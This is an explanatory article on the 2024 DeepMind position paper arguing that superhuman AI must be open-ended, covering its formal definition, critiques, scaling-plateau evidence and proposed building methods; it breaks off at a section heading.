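# "Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence": the 2024 position paper, its argument and its reception

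## What is the paper, and how does it define open-endedness?

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) is a position paper that argues for a view of what AI would need to surpass people across a wide range of tasks. It contains no experiments of its own. Edward Hughes and Michael Dennis led the work, with Jack Parker-Holder, Feryal Behbahani, Aditi Mavalankar, Yuge Shi, Tom Schaul and Tim Rocktäschel. All eight were at Google DeepMind in London. They released a preprint in June 2024, and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) published the paper in its July proceedings, with "Position" added to the front of the title. ICML also selected it for a fifteen-minute oral presentation, which the programme lists for 25 July 2024 in a session on agents and world modeling.

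Hughes and colleagues hold that any artificial superhuman intelligence (ASI), meaning AI that does a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match, must be open-ended. Roughly, this means it must keep producing things that are new to an observer and that the observer can still learn from. They argue that foundation models (large models trained on broad data and then used for many tasks, such as language models) are not open-ended but provide something that earlier open-ended systems lacked. The argument depends on the meaning of "open-ended", which researchers had disputed for about three decades.

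### Earlier definitions

The term "open-endedness" comes from artificial life, a field whose researchers try to recreate lifelike processes in software, robots or chemistry. In *On Creativity and Open-Endedness*, Soros, Adams and colleagues (2024) trace the phrase "open-ended evolution" to the 1990s and describe how researchers usually study it. They build a virtual world with the features of nature they think matter, run it, and see how long it keeps producing new things and why it stops. A 1999 definition requires that a system's components keep evolving new forms instead of halting at a stable optimum, and one from 2008 requires that complexity be able to grow indefinitely. Soros and colleagues found no agreed measure, and *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (December 2025) still reported no full consensus on the definition.

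Hughes and colleagues single out two predecessors. In 2014 Lisa Soros and Kenneth Stanley gave four necessary conditions for an evolutionary process to be open-ended: individuals must meet some minimal criterion before they reproduce, new individuals must create new ways of meeting it, individuals must decide for themselves how to interact with the world, and the encoding of an organism must not limit how complex it can get. Hughes and colleagues wanted a definition that also covers systems that do not evolve. Olivier Sigaud and colleagues came closer in 2023, calling a process open-ended if, at any moment, it will go on to generate something new from a given observer's perspective. But this could include television static, which nobody wants to count as open-ended, because every frame of it is new in some sense.

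### The two conditions

In the formal definition, a *system* produces a sequence of *artifacts* X₁, X₂, X₃, …, which might be game-playing policies, proofs or designs. An *observer* sees the first t artifacts and predicts a later one, artifact T. A *loss* ℓ(t,T) measures how wrong the prediction is. Because the system may be partly random, the definition uses the expected loss E[ℓ(t,T)], which one could estimate by averaging over many identical copies of the system. The system is open-ended for that observer if and only if it meets two conditions.

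**Novelty:** for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T with E[ℓ(t,T′)] > E[ℓ(t,T)].

**Learnability:** whenever T > t′ > t, E[ℓ(t,T)] > E[ℓ(t′,T)].

Novelty means that, for an observer whose knowledge stops at a given moment, every future artifact is eventually followed by one that is harder to predict. Learnability means that seeing more of the artifacts that precede a given future artifact always makes that artifact easier to predict.

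Novelty is easier to satisfy than learnability. The next artifact need not be harder to predict, as long as a later one is, and the increases can be so small that the observer's loss never exceeds some limit. Learnability requires every artifact to help the observer predict every later one, so a single exact repeat of an old artifact could violate it.

Hughes and colleagues illustrate novelty and learnability with a system that designs aircraft. A mouse may find every design novel but cannot grasp the principles, so the system is not learnable for the mouse. A superintelligent alien with vast aerospace knowledge can analyze the designs but finds nothing new in them. The system is open-ended only for a student of aerospace engineering, who finds the designs both surprising and instructive.

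Their other test case is the noisy television, a standard problem in research on curious agents, because an agent that seeks surprise may keep watching static. If the screen shows uniform random noise, the observer gradually learns the noise distribution, so the television is learnable. After that, only irreducible chance remains and the television is no longer novel. (Under the formula, it is never novel if the observer makes the same forecast for every future frame, because frame 1,000 is then no harder to predict than frame 10.) If a remote control instead keeps switching the television to a channel with a random, arbitrary distribution, past channels carry no information about the next one, so learnability fails. Hughes and colleagues write only that the observer "may experience novelty" in this case, and their caution seems right. If the same random process picks every channel, distant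 channels are no harder to predict than the next one, so the strict novelty condition fails as well.

### Observer, loss and time horizon

Whether a system counts as open-ended depends largely on who is observing it. Hughes and colleagues treat humans as the most important observers for AI research, because the aim is to make things people value, but they allow any observer so that the definition can also cover biological evolution and systems beyond human ability. They also allow a system to observe itself, and call this internal judge a *proxy observer* when its judgments of novelty and learnability feed back into what the system produces.

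The observer also chooses the loss, which is how the definition accounts for *interestingness*, the quality that makes an artifact worth attention. A research student following another lab's papers, for example, will try to predict the methods and ignore the choice of font. The observer must fix the loss in advance, without knowledge of the system. Otherwise the student could call any set of papers open-ended without reading them, because the surprise could come from research the student had invented.

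The definition includes a *time horizon* τ because observers do not watch forever. A system is finitely open-ended if it meets the conditions for t and T below τ, and infinitely open-ended if it does so however large τ becomes. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a person reading increasingly complex Wikipedia articles in a suitable order. The reader keeps being surprised and learning until their memory fills up. Then they forget what a derivative is, the article on the chain rule gets harder instead of easier, and learnability fails. Taken literally, a finite horizon conflicts with the novelty condition, because any finite list of artifacts contains one that is hardest to predict, and no artifact within the horizon can be harder. One has to read "always a harder one" loosely there, or let T′ lie beyond the horizon.

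The appendices give variants of the definition. One makes learnability probabilistic, so the chance that extra history fails to reduce the loss on artifact T must stay below some small δ. Another restates both conditions in terms of compression. An artifact is novel if the observer needs a longer binary code to describe it given what they have already seen, and the sequence is learnable if more history always shortens the code. Hughes and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that this version is equivalent to the main definition under appropriate conditions. They expect several variants to be useful, much as mathematicians use several notions of convergence.

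### A random walk passes the test

How much do the two conditions exclude by themselves? The calculation below is not in the paper, nor in the published replies to it.

Take two sources of numbers. The first is a simple noisy television: each value comes independently from one distribution with a fixed, unknown mean and variance 1, and the observer guesses the average of the values so far. The expected squared error is then 1 + 1/t. The second is a random walk, where each value is the last one plus independent noise with mean zero and variance s². The observer guesses that the walk will stay where it is. Between value t and value T the walk takes T − t independent steps, and their variances add, so the expected squared error is (T − t)s². With s² = 1:

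| Values seen (t) | Noise, T = 5 | Noise, T = 6 | Noise, T = 7 | Walk, T = 5 | Walk, T = 6 | Walk, T = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The values for the noise fall in each column, so the noise is learnable, but they stay flat along each row, so it is not novel. The definition therefore excludes noise, as Hughes and colleagues intended. The random walk's values also fall in each column, but they rise without limit along each row. The walk therefore meets the definition of infinitely open-ended, even though the observer only ever learns its current position.

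Hughes and colleagues could answer this objection, since they hold that what is interesting depends on the choice of loss. Someone who cares about aircraft would choose a loss that ignores the position of a wandering number, and for that observer the walk produces nothing novel or learnable. This defends the definition, but it means that the loss, rather than the two conditions, must separate the worthwhile from the worthless, and the definition leaves the loss almost entirely unspecified. The reply also fits poorly with the paper's claim that learnability "guarantees that this information gain holds meaning" for the observer. The walk is a counterexample to that claim, unless "meaning" is just whatever the loss scores.

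Two remarks in the appendices suggest repairs. In one, Hughes and colleagues propose subtracting from the loss an estimate of the part due to chance, as a practical aid for algorithms. All of the walk's error is due to chance, so nothing would be left to count as novel. But random mutation also drives evolution, and the paper credits mutation with the novelty of one evolutionary system it counts as open-ended, so a crude subtraction could exclude the cases the definition is meant to include.

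The probabilistic version is better at excluding the random walk, which is a little surprising because Hughes and colleagues call it weaker. With normally distributed steps, seeing a second value of the walk makes the prediction of the third worse in about 35 percent of runs, and this share approaches one half for later values. The walk therefore fails for any constant δ below one half. Many plausible candidates for open-endedness might fail too, because seeing one more artifact rarely gives reliable help in predicting one far in the future. Hughes and colleagues leave open whether δ should vary with t, t′ and T. If it may approach one half for distant artifacts, the walk meets the condition again.

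*TerraLingua* (2026) instead makes accumulation part of the definition, using "open-endedness" to mean sustained novelty together with the retention and elaboration of earlier inventions. In its simulated world, language-model agents gather food, reproduce and leave written artifacts behind. Its experiments suggest that more novelty doesn't always bring more accumulation. With abundant food, 1.06 percent of artifacts scored as highly novel, compared with 0.21 percent in the baseline condition, but the longest chains of artifacts building on one another averaged 102 links, compared with 175 in the baseline. This evidence is weaker than it appears, because a language model assigned both the novelty scores and the lines of descent, and because the populations with abundant food died out after about 419 time steps on average, compared with 1,671 in the baseline, which left them much less time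 to build long chains.

### Can anyone measure it?

Susan Stepney and Simon Hickinbotham, who work on artificial life, doubt that quantifying open-endedness is the right goal. They think an open-ended system will eventually outgrow any model researchers make of its behavior, along with any measure based on that model. They would rather study the mechanisms that produce open-endedness, and *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* takes the same position.

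Hughes and colleagues disagree, arguing that fixing the observer makes open-endedness an objective property that researchers can prove theorems about and study in experiments. For human observers, researchers would test how well people predict what the system does next. The paper suggests three ways to begin: ask people to rate artifacts for novelty and learnability, have a language model rate them, or train a prediction algorithm on the artifacts as they arrive and track its errors. It also suggests that all "reasonable" observers might eventually agree, if "reasonable" means that their predictions come to approximate Solomonoff induction, an idealized method that weighs every computable explanation of the data.

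This is a good answer to the worry that an observer-dependent definition is merely subjective, but it seems weaker against Stepney and Hickinbotham's objection. The observer must fix the loss before knowing anything about the system, and the loss scores only certain features. If the system starts to innovate in a feature that the loss ignores, the measurement misses it. Revising the loss to include that feature would break the rule that keeps observers honest. Also, no finite record can confirm that there is "always a harder artifact to come", because that is a claim about an endless future. Experiments can only judge open-endedness relative to one observer, one loss and one horizon, though that may still be useful.

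### Novelty without improvement

In a more recent objection, *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (June 2026), Zhu and Van Roy of Stanford point out that an agent can keep generating novel and learnable policies without getting better at anything. For example, if an agent's policy follows a random walk and predictions of its settings are scored by squared error, the sequence of policies is both novel and learnable, but the agent's performance doesn't improve.

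Their alternative drops the observer and brings in a reward. They work with *bandits*, problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses an action and receives a noisy reward, and in which its choices never change the situation it faces. Let θ stand for the unknown facts about the environment. The *bit-equivalent* of a reward level ρ is the least information about θ that an agent needs, on average, to choose an action with expected reward of at least ρ. In symbols,

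B_ρ = inf I(θ; A), over all random choices of action A whose expected reward is at least ρ,

where I(θ; A) is the mutual information between the facts and the action, a measure of how much the choice reflects the facts. Zhu and Van Roy call an environment open-ended if some agent can earn rewards whose bit-equivalent, averaged over the first T steps, grows at least in proportion to T. Higher reward alone does not count, since some environments give away large rewards to agents that know almost nothing.

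Familiar bandit problems fail this test. With ten possible actions, specifying which one to choose takes at most log 10, or about 2.3, nats of information, so the bit-equivalent never exceeds that, however long the agent plays. Even infinitely many actions are not enough if their average rewards are drawn independently from one distribution, because the average bit-equivalent then grows no faster than log T.

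To show that something can pass, Zhu and Van Roy construct the "insatiable linear bandit", in which an agent faces an endless row of switches and may turn on any finite number of them. Each switch adds a fixed amount to the reward, drawn from a normal distribution with mean −1 and variance 1, so only about one in six is worth turning on, and the agent has to find out which. More reward is always available, and getting it always takes more knowledge. An agent confined to the first M switches is limited to M log 2 nats. Standard Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws a guess from its current beliefs and acts as if the guess were true, fails because it would have to turn on infinitely many switches at once. An agent that widens its range of switches on a suitable schedule succeeds.

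The objection is right that novelty and learnability do not imply improvement. It is a stronger objection to the hope that building open-ended systems will lead to ASI than to Hughes and colleagues' main thesis, that superhuman AI must be open-ended, because that thesis does not require every open-ended system to be capable. Zhu and Van Roy say that the bit-equivalent covers only bandits, and that it still has to be extended to environments that have states or change over time. Go and simulated 3D worlds both have states, so the bit-equivalent cannot yet replace the 2024 definition for the cases that Hughes and colleagues care about. It also needs a reward, and biological evolution has no built-in one.

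### The definition in use

Wang, Nativi and colleagues (2025) applied the definition term by term to their own training method, ROTATE. It trains an agent to cooperate with partners it has never met, in the cooking game Overcooked and in a simple foraging game. ROTATE alternates between generating a teammate with whom the agent does badly and training the agent to do better. The agent is the observer and the generated teammates are the artifacts. The loss ℓ(t,T) is *cooperative regret*, the score teammate T gets with its best possible partner minus the score it gets with the agent as trained up to round t. This partly answers Zhu and Van Roy's objection, because a falling loss here means better play.

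Wang and colleagues state that novelty holds "by construction", since each new teammate is trained to maximize the agent's regret. That does not quite follow. The generator targets the current agent, whereas the novelty condition concerns an agent frozen at an earlier round t and requires later teammates to be ever harder for *that* agent. A teammate trained to exploit the round-20 agent's weaknesses might be easy for the round-5 agent. In most tasks, their regret curves show peak regret per round declining over training, but this does not settle whether the condition holds. The curves pair each agent with the teammate trained against it, and testing the condition would require pairing earlier agents with teammates from later rounds.

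As evidence of learnability, they point to learning curves in which the agent's scores with unseen test teammates rise over training. They correctly show that, for a fixed teammate, a higher normalized score is equivalent to lower regret. But the definition requires the agent to improve at every step with each teammate ROTATE will later generate, while the curves show average improvement on a test set. The evidence makes it plausible that ROTATE is learnable in the looser, probabilistic sense. One could check the definition directly by saving the agent at every round, pairing each saved agent with every later teammate, and filling in the grid of scores.

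## Why would superhuman AI have to be open-ended?

Hughes and colleagues argue for their main thesis in a few sentences of their introduction. Laid out in steps, the argument is:

1. An ASI, by definition, does a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match.
2. Individual people and whole societies accumulate new knowledge and technology through open-ended invention.
3. Therefore an ASI must be open-ended too.

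The conclusion also depends on the premise that an ASI must beat people at accumulating new knowledge. This is a natural assumption, since few would call a machine superintelligent if it could not do research. The definition of open-endedness concerns only what a system produces, so a machine that made discoveries very differently from people would still qualify, provided the observer could learn from the results.

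The phrase "no human can match" is also a problem, because the comparison is with the best individual, and an individual is open-ended for a limited time at most, like the Wikipedia reader with a full memory. Only societies keep inventing for thousands of years. A machine could outdo every scientist over a scientific career and then run out of ideas. Unless "superhuman" means outdoing humanity as a whole, the argument supports open-endedness only over a long but finite horizon.

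### Why not collect the data in advance?

Hughes and colleagues also argue that training on ever more human data is unlikely to produce open-endedness as a by-product. They accept that a sufficient dataset is possible in principle, because any ASI would have consumed some total amount of data. But they think it unlikely that anyone could collect that data efficiently beforehand.

Hughes and colleagues argue that novelty depends on what the observer has already seen. A proof surprises a student only once, so an open-ended system has to keep adjusting to what it has already produced and to what its observer now believes. A static dataset could teach this skill only if it showed clearly how discoveries built on one another, which people seldom record neatly. Hughes and colleagues prefer the scientific method as a model, in which people form hypotheses, test them, record what survives and start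 again from there, so the dataset grows as the work proceeds.

The paper is right about novelty, but this means only that a system must take account of the observer's history when it acts. It could still have learned to do so from old data. A teacher who trained only by watching recorded lessons could adapt to a new pupil by listening to that pupil. Whether there are enough good recordings is an empirical question, so this second argument is a forecast about the supply of data, which is a much weaker claim than the title's "essential".

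### Four test cases

Hughes and colleagues apply the definition to three systems they consider open-ended but narrow, and to foundation models, which they consider general but not open-ended. They judge these cases informally, without measuring novelty or learnability.

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that surpassed the best human players of the board game Go, trained partly by playing against itself. Its artifacts are the successive policies, or ways of choosing moves, that it produces during training. Expert players find them novel because AlphaGo wins with moves that a professional would rarely play. The policies are also learnable, because people who study AlphaGo's games get better results against it, although later policies still beat them. The rules of Go keep the search manageable but also limit it, so self-play at Go cannot lead to discoveries that combine ideas from different sciences.

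Even in this case, whether the system counts as open-ended depends on the observer. An oracle that knows the optimal strategy, and tracks only how each policy performs against it, never finds anything novel. An average player eventually stops learning because the moves become too strange to use. An open-ended system may also fail to explore thoroughly. Hughes and colleagues cite research that found strategies that beat reimplementations of AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, and are simple enough for amateurs to learn.

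AdA, also from DeepMind, is an agent that learns to solve tasks in a simulated 3D world called XLand2. The world has 25 billion task variants, which combine different landscapes with different games, and training favors those the agent can learn most from. The artifacts are copies of the agent saved at successive points in training. A person trying to predict what the agent can do keeps seeing new abilities, because it handles an ever wider range of environments that it did not train on. The order of the tasks makes the growth of its skills understandable, and therefore learnable.

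After about a month of training, however, novelty starts to level off. Hughes and colleagues attribute this to the limited richness of the tasks and the limited size of the agent's neural network, and they think AdA would almost certainly not be open-ended with ten times the computing power. This is probably the most informative of their examples, because it suggests that variations on the same few elements can stop being surprising long before an agent has tried all 25 billion of them.

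POET trains a population of agents, each paired with a terrain that changes during training. These pairs are the artifacts, and random mutation of the terrains supplies the novelty. Each mutation is small, so a terrain's ancestors are a good guide to its features, which makes the sequence learnable. POET also sometimes moves agents between terrains. Skills learned on one terrain can then help on another, and agents eventually solve terrains that direct training on those terrains fails to solve. The system stops producing novelty once the agents can handle every terrain that its settings can describe.

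The paper calls POET novel and learnable because it makes random changes in small steps, but this is equally true of the random walk described earlier. POET is more interesting than a random walk because it selects terrains for the challenge they pose and its agents acquire skills, but the formal conditions include neither feature.

### Why foundation models fail the test

The paper also applies its noisy television example to foundation models. Developers typically train these models on a fixed dataset. An observer who can model that dataset will eventually be able to predict everything about the outputs except their randomness, after which they are no longer novel.

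One can show this in a line if the outputs are independent samples from a fixed distribution P. Let x̂ₜ be the forecast of an observer who stops learning at time t. Then for every later T,

E[ℓ(t,T)] = E[ℓ(x̂ₜ, X)], where X is a fresh sample from P.

T does not appear on the right-hand side. Every future output is therefore equally hard to predict, and novelty fails.

This version is in one way stronger than the paper's argument, because it covers observers who know almost nothing about the training data, as long as they make the same forecast for every future output. But it depends heavily on the outputs being independent. Finite open-endedness is compatible with a fixed stock of knowledge, as the Wikipedia example shows, but not with random sampling from that stock.

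Hughes and colleagues concede that the reasoning doesn't hold for foundation models in actual use. Developers retrain the models on new data, including data from the models' own interactions with people, so the distribution changes. A model's output also depends on its context, the text it is working from, which can include its earlier outputs. They write that a model could in principle use its context to recombine ideas in an open-ended way, given an outside check on validity. A proof checker or a laboratory experiment could provide this check.

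After these concessions, the negative verdict on foundation models applies to a model sampled repeatedly with the same prompt, but not to an agent that works on a problem for days, reads its own notes and tests its ideas. Hughes and colleagues also say that foundation models look less open-ended on narrower tasks such as planning, but the studies they cite for this are from 2023 and 2024, and such evidence goes out of date quickly.

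### Superhuman but not open-ended

AlphaGo also provides a counterexample to the main thesis. If its developers stopped training it and kept only the final policy, it would still beat every human at Go, but it would be the same artifact every day. Later copies would be no harder to predict than earlier ones, so the sequence would not be novel to anyone. A machine with a fixed skill of this quality for each of ten thousand tasks, from translation to medical diagnosis, would meet the paper's definition of ASI by doing a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match, yet it would not be open-ended.

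Hughes and colleagues could answer that a "wide range" of tasks has to include invention. That seems fair, but it makes the thesis close to true by definition, because "superhuman" then includes the ability to keep discovering things. The thesis would still have some use as a warning that high scores on a fixed list of tasks are not enough.

The frozen machine also shows that the word "essential" is ambiguous. The abstract calls open-endedness "an essential property of any artificial superhuman intelligence", whereas the title says it is essential *for* ASI. AlphaGo's training was open-ended, according to the paper, but the finished player is not. An ASI might likewise come from an open-ended process without being open-ended itself. The frozen machine does not refute the weaker claim that producing an ASI requires an open-ended process, and that claim matters more for the research program.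 However, it needs evidence about which training methods work and cannot follow from a definition of ASI.

Another difficulty is that open-endedness depends on the observer. If a system's work becomes so advanced that people can no longer learn from it, the system stops being open-ended for them, as Hughes and colleagues acknowledge in their section on safety. The system is no less capable, though, so if "open-ended" means open-ended to humans, a superhuman machine could stop qualifying because its work had advanced too far beyond them. If it means open-ended to some observer or other, the claim is much easier to satisfy and correspondingly less informative, since a random walk is open-ended to an observer with a suitable loss.

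In their conclusion, Hughes and colleagues choose humans as the observers, writing that progress toward ASI requires "novel and learnable artifacts for a human observer". Their appendix contains material for a better answer. They write there that open-ended systems stay open-ended only while they can "educate" their observers, and that superhuman intelligence will interest people only as far as people can learn to understand it. A system can also observe itself, as AlphaGo does when it plays against its own policy, meets something unexpected and learns from it. A person does this through a series of "Eureka moments", each of which surprises them and prepares them for the next.

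These remarks suggest splitting the thesis into two claims. The first is that an ASI must be open-ended to itself, because otherwise it would stop making discoveries. The second is that it *should* also be open-ended to humans, because otherwise they could neither use nor oversee what it discovers. The second claim is about which systems are worth building, so a system whose discoveries humans could no longer follow would not refute it.

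This seems to be the best defense available, but the definition requires the loss to be fixed without any knowledge of the system, which a system observing itself could hardly do. Someone else would have to choose the loss, or that requirement would need rewording. The frozen machine also remains a counterexample to the first half, unless discovery is one of the tasks.

### Has scaling reached a plateau?

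In the paper's one testable forecast, Hughes and colleagues write that for foundation models trained on passive data, improvement "by scaling alone will soon plateau" and will not be enough for ASI. Passive data means data that people have already produced, rather than experience the system gathers by acting.

The natural measure is *pretraining loss*, also called log-perplexity, which tracks how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) before any later training. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that it is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct next token, so lower is better. *Scaling laws*, which Weng (2026) reviews in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, describe how this loss falls as a power of model size, amount of data and computing power.

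AI companies had long kept such figures to themselves, but in November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published them for the company's base models in Pachocki (2026), *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The models were tested on held-out code from OpenAI's own codebase. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 later began producing groundbreaking mathematics. These losses mean that the models gave the correct next token a typical (geometric mean) probability of about 37, 40 and 47 percent.

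The evaluation organization METR fitted two straight lines to the data for 13 models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that pretraining changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 and began improving again with GPT-5.3.

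For about a year and a half after the paper appeared, OpenAI's curve looked much like the predicted plateau, but then it turned sharply downward. Pretraining as a whole has clearly not stalled, and Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published a curve for Anthropic's models that also falls over time. But the forecast was about scaling *alone*, and a plot of loss against date combines the effects of larger training runs and better methods. A plot of loss against training compute, which Raschka would like to see, would help to separate them.

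A rough calculation shows how much faster compute would have to grow for scale alone to explain a sevenfold acceleration. The simplest scaling law is L = aC^(−α), where L is the loss, C is compute, and a and α are constants that depend on the method. If compute grows at a steady exponential rate g, the loss falls at the rate αgL per year, which slows slightly as L shrinks. With unchanged methods, a sevenfold acceleration would therefore require g to rise more than sevenfold. If compute had been doubling every year, it would now have to grow more than a hundredfold every year.

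A one-time catch-up could produce this over a few months, though it sounds implausible as a trend. The LessWrong user gw (2026) proposes in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem around March 2026, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and used computing power it had in reserve. If this is right, the flat stretch is poor evidence that scaling had reached a limit, since OpenAI was not scaling much, and the steep stretch is poor evidence that scaling alone works, since the accumulated research contributed too.

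Scale and method may not be fully separable. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes techniques that help little in small training runs and a great deal in large ones. The benefit of such a technique comes partly from the method and partly from the scale, and there is no single correct way to divide it between them.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with every combination of yearly model designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given benchmark performance by a factor of 12.0, and better model designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Most of the gain therefore came from collecting and filtering text that people had already written. Such text is still passive data, but the gain did not come from scaling alone.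 Patel and Han warn that careful filtering may matter less for large models. They also say that the leading companies use synthetic data widely, and they did not test how far it can replace human text. If model-generated text contributed much to the 2026 improvement, that improvement did not come from passive data in the position paper's sense.

The measurements are also open to doubt. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, which divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the figures may not correct for this. The held-out dataset is also small. These problems could distort the shape of the curve, but they seem unlikely to explain the whole drop.

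Capabilities kept rising during the plateau years while the loss barely moved, which gives the paper some support. GPT-4o and OpenAI's later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. The research organization Epoch AI also finds that progress sped up on three of four measures around the time developers began to use more reinforcement learning, more computing power per answer and explicit reasoning. The exception was a coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools.

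Learning from one's own attempts is closer to what Hughes and colleagues recommend than passive training is, but it need not be open-ended. Reinforcement learning on a fixed collection of problems could level off as AdA did. Pachocki also reads the history differently, and holds that the other methods are mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. On that view, pretraining remains the main source of progress even when the visible gains arrive later. The loss curves cannot show which view is right because, as Kaplan points out, pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement-learning stage.

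### The mathematical results of 2026

AI-generated mathematics might seem a more direct test, since a proof of a famous open problem is new to every human observer. In 2026, for example, an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow. gw infers from the labels on OpenAI's loss chart that the model was either GPT-6.2 Astra or an internal model that shares its pretraining.

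This information concerns the base model. According to overfeed.news's summary of OpenAI's post, chain-of-thought reasoning, the working that a model writes out before it answers, does not reduce perplexity. A loss of 0.76 therefore does not show how long the system reasoned, how many attempts it made, or how much people steered it. Applying the paper's definition would also require knowing whether the system chose its own problems and whether its earlier results helped with later ones. Even a complete account of the Navier–Stokes proof would not be enough, because it would describe a single artifact, and novelty and learnability are properties of a sequence.

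## How did the authors propose to build it, and what has been built since?

Earlier open-ended systems could search indefinitely but had little to guide the search. Random changes to a program usually break it, and most surprising results would be uninteresting to people. Hughes and colleagues propose combining an open-ended algorithm with a foundation model. The algorithm keeps a record of what exists, prompts the model for variations, and chooses which to build on with the model's help. Because the model has learned from so much human text and code, its changes tend to make sense, and it has also learned much of what people find interesting. The authors suggest that "only a few remaining steps" may separate this combination from open-endedness.

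When the model helps to choose candidates, it acts as a proxy observer for a person, who cannot look at thousands of them an hour. Older systems used simple numbers such as temporal-difference error, the gap between the value an agent predicted and the value it then found. A large gap can mark something worth learning, but it can also mark noise. A language model can instead compare two tasks and pick the more interesting one, and researchers had already used such models to reward agents and order their tasks. The drawback is that the search then depends on the model's choices. If the model's choices don't match what people care about, the system's output may stay novel and learnable only for the model.

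Hughes and colleagues sketch four overlapping ways to build such a system, which they present as neither a prescription nor a complete list.

### Reinforcement learning

A reinforcement-learning agent partly chooses its own experience, because it can either collect known rewards or explore. If it also sets its own goals, the sequence of goals can itself be open-ended. The paper's example is Voyager, a 2023 system that used the language model GPT-4 to play the video game Minecraft. It works in a loop:

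1. GPT-4 looks at the player's surroundings and possessions and proposes a task slightly beyond its current skills.
2. It writes a program for the task, drawing on a library of programs that worked before.
3. The program runs in the game, and GPT-4 revises it in light of errors and results.
4. A separate call to GPT-4 judges whether the task is complete.
5. If so, the program joins the library, where later programs can reuse it.

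Voyager obtained 3.3 times as many distinct items as earlier agents, without changing GPT-4's parameters. Its library lets it use old discoveries to make new ones. But Minecraft has a fixed set of items, so an observer who cares only about items will eventually see nothing new.

The paper also suggests training several agents together. As each one learns, the best strategy for the others changes, which could keep producing new behavior.

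### Self-improvement

Here a model generates its own training data and judges it. A clear example is the self-rewarding language models that Weizhe Yuan and colleagues at Meta and New York University built in 2024. Their model wrote new instructions and several answers to each, then graded the answers on a five-point scale. The researchers trained it to prefer its highest-graded answers to its lowest-graded ones, and the improved model then wrote and graded the next batch. On a test that used another language model as judge, its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9 percent after the first round of training to 20.4 percent after the third.

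Three rounds are little evidence that the process can continue indefinitely. A model that grades its own answers can also reward its own mistakes. Hughes and colleagues write that self-improvement needs a scalable way to evaluate performance, and they suggest giving the model tools such as search engines, simulators and code interpreters. Running code in an interpreter can reveal errors in a program the model graded as correct, but not whether the program was worth writing.

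### Task generation

An agent stops learning when its tasks become too easy or too hard, so it needs a steady supply of tasks in between. Researchers call the challenge of supplying them the "problem problem". Hughes and colleagues suggest using the internet as a training environment, or learning a *world model*, a simulator that predicts what will happen next.

Their example is Genie, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2024. According to Air Street Press' *2025 is the year of open-endedness* (2025), a write-up of a talk by Hughes, Genie was trained on 200,000 hours of gameplay video from the internet. The videos did not record which buttons the players pressed, so Genie learned to infer a small set of actions from the changes between frames. It turns a starting image into a playable world by generating the next frame each time the user picks an action.

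To turn a playable world into a task, the paper proposes adding a learned reward model to judge whether an agent has succeeded, and an algorithm that picks worlds at the edge of the agent's ability. Parker-Holder, one of the paper's eight authors, started the Genie project and now leads DeepMind's world-models team, according to SXSW London's *Jack Parker-Holder*. His team's Genie 3, from August 2025, turns text prompts into worlds that a user can explore in real time at 24 frames per second. Speedrun's *Inside Google DeepMind's Quest to Build Infinite Digital Worlds* quotes him and his co-lead, Shlomi Fruchter, as saying that world models allow training in "an unlimited curriculum of rich simulation environments".

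AdA's novelty leveled off despite 25 billion task variants, which is a reason to doubt that unlimited worlds would produce unlimited learning. For learning to continue, new worlds would have to keep requiring new skills.

### Evolutionary algorithms

Evolutionary methods make variations, keep the good ones and vary those again. In DeepMind's FunSearch, a person first writes an outline of a program and an evaluator that scores the results. The algorithm then gives a language model some high-scoring programs, and the model writes a new version. The evaluator runs the new program and, if it works, FunSearch stores it in a database with its score.

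One problem given to FunSearch was to find large *cap sets*, collections of points in a grid with no three on a line. FunSearch found a set of 512 points in a grid with eight dimensions and three positions along each, where the previous best had 496. A computer can check a cap set exactly, so no proxy for human taste was necessary.

A fixed evaluator also limits how long the search can continue. Consider only the programs that break the record, with scores s₁ < s₂ < s₃ and so on, and an observer who always predicts that the current record will stand. The loss is

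ℓ(t,T) = s_T − s_t.

This rises with T, so the records are novel, and falls as t rises, so they are learnable. A search that kept breaking its record forever would be open-ended for this observer. But the eight-dimensional grid has only 3⁸ = 6,561 points, and each record set must be at least one point larger than the last, so the records must run out. To continue, the system needs a new problem, which in FunSearch a person has to supply. Hughes and colleagues recognized that the approach was restricted to specific domains, and described extending code evolution to a more general setting as an open problem.

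### Three later systems

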